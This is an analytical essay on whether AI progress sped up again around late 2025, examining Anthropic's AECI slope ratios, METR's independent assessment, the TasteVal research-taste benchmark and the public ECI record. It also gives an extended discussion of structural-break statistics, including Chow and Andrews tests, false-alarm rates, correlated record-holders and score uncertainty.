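By 2026, the faster growth that began in 2024 had lasted long enough to serve as a baseline, and analysts began to ask whether progress had sped up again. The evidence for a second speedup is fairly good at Anthropic but weak for the frontier as a whole. Three sets of measurements suggest a change around the end of 2025: Anthropic found an upward bend in its own models' scores, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were growing about twice as fast as before, and the trend in scores on TasteVal, a test of research judgement, breaks in December 2025. But the highest public ECI score was still rising along a nearly straight line in mid-2026.

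### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, roughly by compressing two years of AI progress into one. For this purpose, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, introduced a check on whether general capability is growing faster than before. If it isn't, AI can't be speeding it up, but Anthropic would still have to find the cause of any acceleration.

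The measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It uses the same S-shaped equation but fits it to data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only loosely connected and AECI scores can't be compared with public ECI scores.

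To measure the trend, Anthropic took the best setting of each of its models and kept only the models that beat every earlier Anthropic model. It then fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Epoch AI had searched thousands of dates for the best-fitting break, whereas Anthropic tried breakpoints at the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

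A hypothetical example shows why the choice of breakpoint can matter so much. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each scores 3 points higher than the last, a rate of 12 points a year, until the newest scores 13 points higher. The table shows progress from each possible breakpoint to the newest model.

| Breakpoint | Gain since then | Time | Points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
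| One model before the newest | 13 | 3 months | 52 | 4.3 |
| Two models before | 16 | 6 months | 32 | 2.7 |
| Three models before | 19 | 9 months | 25 | 2.1 |

The unusual gain is the same in every row, but a later breakpoint spreads it over less time. If Anthropic's rate had doubled three models ago and stayed there, all three ratios would be close to 2. The actual ratios vary widely, which suggests that much of the gain came with a single model.

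Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model, so only a few can measure how far it is above earlier models. To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower the score.

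The newest model in a series also strongly influences the last trend line, because there are no later models to correct it. Anthropic therefore recalculated the index as of each past release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards but said it didn't know whether later models would continue at the new rate.

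### Anthropic's explanation in April

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the one it could least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive.

Anthropic had other reasons to doubt that AI had doubled the pace. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from older models, so the bend could not reflect what Mythos Preview itself would add. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed these up and found that they were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

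Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic didn't expect this to speed up overall progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale. By its estimate, doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is

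ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by only 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times.

### METR's assessment in November

The strongest evidence of a second acceleration came from METR, an outside group that had access to Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

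METR compared AECI growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The baseline therefore covers the period when the industry's frontier was already moving at its faster rate. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025 ÷ earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
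| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old rate. The 95% interval lies well above 1, which is good evidence of a speedup if METR's main method is right. But some other methods give ratios as low as 1.1, which is hardly a speedup. The choice of method adds a good deal of uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

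The ratio of 1.4 for all developers is the most awkward result, and METR offers two possible explanations. The index may understate the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean the company's speedup was smaller than 1.9. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other companies' models held most of the records during the baseline period, so if their scores are inflated, the whole group's earlier growth looks faster than it was and the ratio of 1.4 is too low.

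Accounts also use different comparison periods. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace a year earlier, not with its pace over the nineteen months from March 2024. The difference in period matters little if Anthropic's progress was steady over those months.

Anthropic's own estimates had also risen since April. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied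 a factor of 1.97. These estimates are close to METR's, but they all depend on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent confirmation.

### A jump at Mythos Preview or a steeper line

Much of the debate over METR's result is about whether Mythos Preview was an outlier. A one-time jump can look like a faster trend for months, but its effect on the slope ratio should fade. If the hypothetical company above releases four more models that each gain 3 points, its highest ratio falls from 4.3 to 1.7.

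A one-time jump would have to be worth about eleven months of ordinary progress to produce a ratio of 1.9 over a single year without any change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this explanation, with a jump at Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit it. If ordinary progress had followed the jump, including those models should have lowered the estimated ratio, but it rose from the roughly 1.7 in one of Anthropic's recent system cards to 1.9.

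A jump could still account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph in several ways. One version includes only Anthropic's largest family of models at each date, which was Opus until Mythos replaced it. A company may gain a lot at once by moving to a larger kind of model, but it can repeat the gain only by moving to a still larger one. The data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but they don't fit a jump alone.

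That estimate is informal, but it shows how little one can conclude from the points on the graph. The unreleased models also add less information than their number suggests. dprkay notes that two of them have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year. They may be other versions of those public models. A slope 1.6 to 1.9 times the old one fits the AECI data better than either an unchanged slope or a full doubling with no jump.

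### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR tentatively attributes most of the current speedup at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%, to AI. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of the human research behind Mythos Preview. The ratio of 1.9 may therefore reflect two changes, with human advances starting the faster growth and AI assistance sustaining it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

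If METR's figures are correct and AI caused 80% of the speedup from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is a large increase but less than a doubling.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. She reads the July 2026 policy as requiring overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the change plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. AI does not have to account for the whole doubling. Anthropic, however, wrote in the filing for its share sale that it might reach the threshold imminently. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the AECI alone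 is not enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

Cotra also works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, effective labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the necessary gain at about tenfold after some months of faster progress. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

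In April, Anthropic estimated that the same doubling would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold. By that estimate, a twelvefold gain would speed up progress by only about 1.6 times. A large productivity gain is therefore consistent with AI having caused most of the speedup, but whether it is enough for a full doubling depends on how much research progress relies on labour compared with computing power.

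METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, describe in general terms what it had to leave out, and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

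According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial speedup, so they were probably not looking for data to confirm one. But METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. Outsiders can check the AECI arithmetic but not the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup.

A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

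### TasteVal and the break at GPT-5.2

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a much larger change on a narrower measure. Its benchmark tests the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results, which is one part of what AI researchers call taste. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out. This agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so newer models' better programming does not raise their scores.

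The benchmark has eight research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, but in a similar one that they did not use, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. The 24 human experts had the same computing time and coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

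Jaffe and Sherburn's main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When two runs end at different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. Across the 20 models tested, the multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

They then searched for a break at any date and placed it at 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They fitted a separate line on each side of the break, so a one-time jump there would not make the later line steeper.

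| Growth needed to double the compute multiplier | Before GPT-5.2 | Since GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 14.0 (6.6–54) | 3.0 (1.7–5.0) |
| Points on the public ECI | 15.7 | 4.6 (3.1–8.8) |

The intervals for the two doubling times do not overlap, and the central estimates imply growth 4.7 times as fast as before. Most of that change is specific to the benchmark, because each ECI point since GPT-5.2 has corresponded to 3.4 times as many doublings as before. Faster growth in the ECI among the models tested accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.4, and the wide intervals make even that uncertain. TasteVal is therefore evidence that models quickly became better at planning experiments, but weak evidence that general capability began improving faster.

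The result also depends on how performance is measured. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring the computing time each had used. On this measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break (p = 0.12).

These results come from the same runs, and diminishing returns to computing time could explain why they differ. Suppose an expert's score rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

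| Expert's computing time | Share of the expert's final score | Multiplier of a model that ends there after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 30% | 0.06 |
| 5 hours | 60% | 0.13 |
| 20 hours | 90% | 0.5 |
| 40 hours | 100% | 1 |

In this invented case, going from 30% to 60% of the expert's score doubles a model's compute multiplier, while going from 60% to 100%, a smaller proportional gain, increases it eightfold. If frontier models reached the flat part of such curves around the end of 2025, steady improvement in final scores would produce a break in the compute multiplier. The savings in computing time would still be real, and they matter to a laboratory that is short of it. But such a break would not mean that the cause of the models' improvement had changed.

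In one of two further tests, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule for four of the tasks, because researchers at the frontier rarely have such a clear target. The multipliers of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.0 both fell by about half, so the newer model's multiplier was still eight or nine times as large as the older one's. Unclear goals seem to lower the multipliers without much changing how fast they grow, though this is quite uncertain because the test covered only two models and four tasks.

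In the other test, models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments. Their average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing that the last result will repeat gives an error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. A single smooth curve fits the improvement well. Designing good experiments depends partly on predicting their results, and this skill appears to have grown gradually.

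The recent pace may also be hard to sustain. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found none that included a component new to the research literature. The models improved by tuning, combining and adapting known methods, and progress could slow once those gains run out.

### Why the public index stayed nearly straight

A doubling in the rate of frontier progress would have been easy to see in the public ECI. The record score rose by a little under 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, then by 12.5 points in total between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Over that second period, it would have gained about 21 points if the rate had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level in mid-October 2025, and about 16 if it had risen to 1.4 times.

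This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the AECI trend follows one company and the public record follows whichever company is ahead. A company that is behind can speed up for a long time without affecting the record. In the invented example below, company A gains 7 points every six months, while company B gains 5 points every six months in the first year and 10 after that.

| Year | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
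|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 140 | 147 | 154 | 161 | 168 | 175 | 182 |
| Company B | 137 | 142 | 147 | 157 | 167 | 177 | 187 |
| Record | 140 | 147 | 154 | 161 | 168 | 177 | 187 |

Company B doubles its rate of progress after one year, but the record stays on a straight line until B overtakes Company A at the end of the second year, and then it becomes steeper.

nostalgebraist argues that something similar happened with OpenAI's speedup in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The first put OpenAI's models at the frontier for most of the following year. The second is visible in the public ECI without any internal models. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective speedups and is again slightly faster after them, which allowed it to catch up and take the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. The frontier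 did not double its rate twice and is not moving four times as fast as in 2023.

The industry progressed quickly during METR's baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, but according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic was still progressing at its old rate. METR's ratio of 1.9 may therefore measure Anthropic's first speedup rather than a second one. The ratio for all developers is lower, as expected if the other companies had already sped up.

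Adding companies' revenues together can also make growth look faster when no company has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if each company keeps growing at the same rate.

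The two indices also cover different models and tests. Anthropic can include its unreleased models in the AECI, and most of the AECI's benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of the debate, only to selected partners, and it is not among the 13 reasoning models that set public ECI records up to June 2026. A public index will show a company's internal progress late, or not at all if the company never releases the model.

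If Anthropic keeps both its lead and its faster rate, the public record should start to rise more steeply. Two records have been set since June, one on the old trend line and one above it, the second after Epoch AI changed its method. They don't yet show whether the rise has become steeper.

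## How strong the statistical evidence for a break is

Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis tried 5,000 dates for the break and found that April 2024 fit best. A break found by searching is weaker evidence than one found at a date chosen in advance. Random errors make even a steady series bend slightly upwards at some dates and downwards at others, and the search picks the largest bend. If testing one date carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, testing ten unrelated dates and reporting the best one raises that risk to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

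### Fixed dates and searched dates

Economists have standard tests for both situations. For a date fixed in advance they use the Chow test, which compares the squared error around a single trend (RSS₁) with the squared error when the trend may change on that date (RSS₂):

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/q) / (RSS₂/(n − m))

Here q is the number of coefficients that may change, n the number of points and m the total number of fitted coefficients. The numerator measures how much allowing a break improves the fit, and the denominator measures the remaining scatter. F is therefore usually around 1 when there is no break. With two joined lines, only the slope changes, so q is 1 and m is 3.

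When the break date is unknown, the analyst calculates F at every candidate date and keeps the largest value. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives the following thresholds for one changing coefficient, based on 100,000 simulations.

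| Dates searched | 10% risk of a false alarm | 5% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed date | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 70% of the series | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 80% | 7.58 | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

Analysts leave out both ends because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope.

Epoch AI searched the middle 80% of the dates for a break, so at the 5% level F has to exceed 9.11, instead of the 3.79 that applies to a single date fixed in advance. With one changing coefficient, F is the square of the change in slope measured in standard errors, so the change has to be at least 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.9. At a single fixed date, F would exceed 9.11 by chance about once in 400 tests. The search therefore raises the chance of a false positive about as much as 20 independent tests would, rather than 5,000, because neighbouring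 dates give nearly the same fit.

Epoch AI compared one line with two using AIC and BIC, which require weaker evidence to favor a break. With 17 points, two joined lines score better on AIC when F exceeds 3.7 and on BIC when it exceeds 5.5. The AIC threshold is almost the same as the 5% threshold for a fixed break date, even though AIC's penalty counts the date as a parameter.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended these methods to series with several breaks. Hansen's lectures *Structural Breaks* (2012) describe two approaches. An analyst can look for all the breaks at once by trying combinations of dates. This takes nearly 5,000 regressions for two breaks in a series of 100 points, but Bai and Perron found a much faster algorithm for larger numbers of breaks. Alternatively, the analyst can find one break, split the series there and test each part separately. Splitting Epoch AI's series in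 April 2024 leaves only 11 record-holders in the later part, very few for detecting a second acceleration.

The search also has little power to find a break near the end of a series, where any second acceleration would be. For that case, Hansen describes another test by Andrews, which compares the errors of the last few points with those of every earlier stretch of the same length. Only 13 reasoning models set ECI records up to June 2026, so the test could compare the last three with only eight earlier stretches of three. Anthropic used similar logic when it recalculated its index as of each past release.

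### The April 2024 break against the thresholds

Epoch AI did not publish an F-statistic, but one can be worked out from its figures. The calculations below are not Epoch AI's own. They use its AIC values of 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two, and its 17 points:

48.8 − 43.6 = 17·ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) − 4
RSS₁/RSS₂ = e^(9.2/17) ≈ 1.72
F = 14 × (1.72 − 1) ≈ 10

The ratio of 1.72 corresponds to the 42% drop in squared error, and the published BIC values give almost the same F, 9.9.

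An F of 10 would be strong evidence of a break if 8 April 2024 had been chosen in advance. It exceeds the exact thresholds for a fixed date with only 17 data points, which are 4.60 at the 5% level and 8.86 at the 1% level. Andrews's thresholds for a date found by searching the data are higher, and an F of 10 exceeds the one at the 5% level (9.11) but not the one at the 1% level (12.59).

Those thresholds apply only roughly here. They assume a large sample, independent errors and explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time, whereas the date in a trend line always increases. They also don't allow for Epoch AI's requirement that the two lines meet, which makes fits at different dates more alike. The true threshold should therefore be lower, but the small sample raises it. Hansen warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. In an example with US economic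 output from 1960 to 2011, the largest statistic passed the 1% threshold, with a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulated data with no break, keeping the explanatory variables and the size of the errors the same, and repeated the search each time. The p-value rose to 0.106, which is not significant even at the 10% level. Epoch AI's bootstrap can't replace this check. It resamples data that already contain the apparent break, so it can't show how often steady progress would produce an equally large F.

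The uneven scatter is less of a concern. The average squared error of the six record-holders before the break is about seven times that of the later ones, but the Wald statistic, which Hansen recommends, can allow for errors of different sizes. On Epoch AI's published scores, the Wald statistic at the April date is between 11 and 18, depending on the small-sample correction, so the noisiest models don't explain why the break looks significant.

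One could avoid searching for the break date by fixing it at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. On the same scores, two lines that meet on that date have slopes of 9.1 and 16.8 points a year, again a ratio of 1.85. The F statistic is 6.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, this counts as a test of a fixed date only if the date was chosen independently of the scores, and analysts began to focus on reasoning models after seeing how well they did. The data also don't determine the date precisely, since moving the break by five months raises the squared error by only 15%.

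Scores from after the fit don't have this problem, because no one could have chosen the April date to fit them. The single line that best fits the data up to December 2025 predicts 157 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 160 for GPT-6 Astra in September. The two joined lines that best fit the same data predict 163 and 167. The actual scores were 162.5 and 166. But these are only two models, and a line that bends smoothly could have done as well.

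### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. The simulated models' capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year, with random noise, and in some runs progress suddenly sped up. A typical setup had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted two joined lines to the frontier, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of their slopes exceeded a threshold.

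When all models doubled their pace, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate level of noise. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. But the method detected an acceleration in 38% of the series that had none. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

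The 38% false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when progress is steady. The chance that progress is steady after an alarm also depends on how plausible an acceleration was beforehand and how often the method detects real ones. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. At the lowest and highest false-alarm rates, this maximum would be about 7 and 1.9.

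The 2024 slope ratio was 1.95, below the threshold of 2 for flagging a break. Under the same simulated conditions, steady series would reach 1.95 at least as often as they reach 2, so a ratio of this size would be weak evidence by itself.

However, the 38% doesn't apply directly to Epoch AI's December result. The simulated method uses only the slope ratio, so it treats a doubling of the slope estimated from a few models the same as one estimated from many. The F-statistic accounts for the amount of data and the scatter. Ho and colleagues also designed their method to raise an alarm within months, when the later slope is still very uncertain, whereas the December series covers about 20 months after the break. They consider the method ad hoc and suggest more principled ones, such as sequential tests, which control the risk of a false alarm as data accumulate.

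A more relevant simulation would assume steady progress, keep the real release dates and gaps in benchmark coverage, and repeat the December search on each simulated series. The share of series with an F of 10 or more would be the false-alarm rate for the actual result. Epoch AI's December analysis doesn't include such a simulation.

### Record-holders are not independent

The F-test treats the 17 record-holders as independent data points, but ten of them are OpenAI models. Some of these are closely related, such as o3 and o3-pro, so an advance in one usually carries over to the next. Including only record-holders also makes the data points depend on each other, because one overestimated score can keep later models from setting a record.

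On the published scores, the errors around the two joined lines have a correlation of about 0.23 between neighbouring record-holders. A common rough correction for a correlation ρ multiplies the variance of a slope by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), here 1.6, which would reduce F from 10 to about 6. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 3, too low to be significant at the 5% level even if the break date had been fixed in advance. With 17 points, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.24, so the data are compatible with both no correlation and 0.5.

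A deeper problem is that lasting shocks can look like a break even if the average rate of progress never changes. Suppose the gain from each year's research varies at random and every later model keeps it. A few good years in a row would then lift the whole series above its old line. Economists say such a series has a unit root. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends among the field's three major innovations. The simulations by Ho and colleagues don't cover this case, because they add independent noise around a fixed trend.

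One remedy is to analyse the gains between records instead of the scores, but the ECI series has only 16 gains, and some of them are mostly noise. For example, GLaM scored 5 points more than Gopher and came out five days later. A second remedy is to resample whole companies or periods, so that related models stay together. In its December bootstrap, Epoch AI accounted for the effect of choosing record-holders but resampled models individually, as if they were unrelated. In its April report, it left out continuous blocks of the daily data, which is closer to the second remedy, but it did this only to compare forecasts. nostalgebraist's separate series for each company show that much of the 2024 change comes from OpenAI, so the number of independent cases may be closer to one or two than to 17.

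### Errors in the scores

The F-test also treats the scores as exact. The intervals around the scores of the six ECI record-holders before the break average 23 points wide, three times as wide as those for later record-holders. By November 2025, the speedup had raised the record by only about 11 points.

Part of this difference comes from how the scale is set. Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models that both came out after the break, so any uncertainty about how the distance between them compares with earlier progress appears in the earlier scores. Many of these errors are also shared and don't average out, because a misleading old benchmark can shift the scores of several early models in the same direction.

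To include this uncertainty, an analyst would resample the benchmarks repeatedly, each time refitting the index, finding the record-holders again and searching again for a break. Several analyses did part of this. Ho and colleagues refitted their index to 100 random selections of benchmarks and got overall growth rates of 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, but they did not report how the slope ratio varied. In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted its trend lines to 500 resampled versions of the ECI, but it did this to make a forecast and fixed the split between reasoning and other models in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the break date again in each bootstrap sample of their TasteVal results.

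METR's intervals account for some kinds of error better than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Extra runs therefore add less information than independent runs would. METR's intervals largely account for this, because METR resamples whole tasks as well as runs. But they don't account for the fact that difficulty barely changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Correcting for this substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of the estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. Frontier models had horizons in that range around the time of the supposed break. A main author of METR's original paper, writing for METR (2026), also thinks that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

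### How far two measures confirm each other

Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024. If each measure had a 5% risk of a false alarm and their errors were independent, the risk of both giving one would be one in 400. If they shared all their errors, the second measure would add no evidence, and the risk would still be one in 20.

The two measures are partly independent. At first they had no tests in common, since none of the three task collections listed on Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons* was among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used. But they cover many of the same models, and both focus on technical problems that developers train models to solve. Their scores are also calculated in similar ways. Nguyen and Fithian found that a general ability score calculated from METR's data, once rescaled, was almost identical to METR's log horizons.

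Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that a change in the tests could have caused both breaks. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, these benchmarks distinguish between models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they test what reasoning models do best. METR's suite has a similar change in task type between its very short tasks and the longer ones from HCAST. If a long task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole task from about 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on short tasks can therefore show up as rapid improvement on long ones.

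Lewis points out that WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a join, shows no acceleration, but considers the evidence far from conclusive. The timing fits this explanation poorly for METR's series. Lewis places the join at a total score of about 25%, but in the METR results that Epoch AI published with its December analysis, GPT-4 had already scored 36% in March 2023. The frontier had passed the join a year before growth sped up, and the frontier barely moved during that year. The explanation is more plausible for the ECI, where the new benchmarks and the reasoning models arrived at about the same time.

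A fixed set of tests covering 2022 to 2026 would settle much of this, but few tests are both easy enough for GPT-3.5 and hard enough for current models. Analysts could also divide the ECI's benchmarks into two separate groups, such as those from before and after 2024, and look for a break in each. Epoch AI's comparison of four measures was only a partial version of this check, because some of those measures share benchmarks.

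## How the starting date, the unit and the subject tested change the answer

Tests for a break can show that a series changed pace, but the size of the change depends on what the analyst counts as the earlier pace. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fit, reasoning models gain 14.2 ECI points a year and other models 6.4, a ratio of 2.2. The rate for reasoning models changes little with the starting model. It is 13.9 points a year if the line starts at o1 instead of o1-mini, and 14.6 if it starts at Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for other models ranges from about 6 to about 11, depending on which model comes first.

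### Where the earlier trend starts

The highest score among non-reasoning models barely rose in the year after GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023, and then rose by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI fits a single trend line to both years.

Epoch AI published only the line that starts at GPT-4. The other rates below come from fitting straight lines to the same scores, except that the GPT-3.5 score comes from Epoch AI's December 2025 data. Every line ends at GPT-4.5, and the last column is 14.2 divided by the rate.

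| First model in the line | Models | Points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 11 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5, leaving out GPT-4 | 10 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 11 | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 10 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 9 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 8 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

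If the series starts in 2024, reasoning models improved about a third faster than the others, instead of more than twice as fast. The gap is then 3.4 points a year, more than four times its standard error. That calculation assumes that the scores are exact and the record-holders are independent, so it overstates the certainty, but some speedup probably remains even against the fastest baseline.

The LLaMA-65B row shows that including this one model, which Meta released 18 days before GPT-4, raises the earlier rate by half. Epoch AI had good reason to leave it out, since it was never at the frontier, but a rate that changes this much with one extra model is not well measured.

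The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored more than 5 points above any other company's model from that year. The closest was Anthropic's Claude Instant, at 121.1. GPT-4's score may be a little too high by chance, since OpenAI's June version scored 121.9, more than 4 points lower, although the intervals for the two versions overlap. If the March version's true score was also about 122, the line from GPT-4 would rise by a little over 8 points a year and the slope ratio would be 1.7. However, measurement error can't explain the whole lull, because METR's time horizons also barely moved over the same months.

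If GPT-4 simply arrived early, leaving it out of a longer series should reveal the underlying rate. In a series that starts with GPT-3.5, the rate is 5.9 points a year with GPT-4 and 6.3 without it, so including GPT-4 makes little difference. The record rose by only about 8 points in the two years from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, and almost all of that rise came with GPT-4. GPT-4's early arrival can explain why the second year was flat, but it can't explain why progress was slow over the two years as a whole.

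This check depends heavily on the score for GPT-3.5, which has an interval from 104 to 122. The September data include three later versions, all called GPT-3.5 Turbo, with scores of 113, 114 and 118. If the true score of the 2022 original were 113, the rate without GPT-4 would be 8.2 points a year and the slope ratio would be 1.7. If it were 104, the bottom of the interval, the ratio would fall to 1.3, the same as for a series that starts with Claude 3 Opus.

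The result also depends on where the earlier line ends. Five of the nine models in the line from Claude 3 Opus came out after o1-mini, so that line does not strictly describe the period before reasoning models. If the line ends at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last record-holder before any reasoning model, the rate is 2.3 points a year when the line starts at GPT-4 and 11.5 when it starts at Claude 3 Opus. The slope ratios are then 6.2 and 1.2. The 11.5 rate is based on only four models released within sixteen weeks, during which the record rose by 3.5 points, and the interval for Claude 3 Opus alone is nearly 7 points wide.

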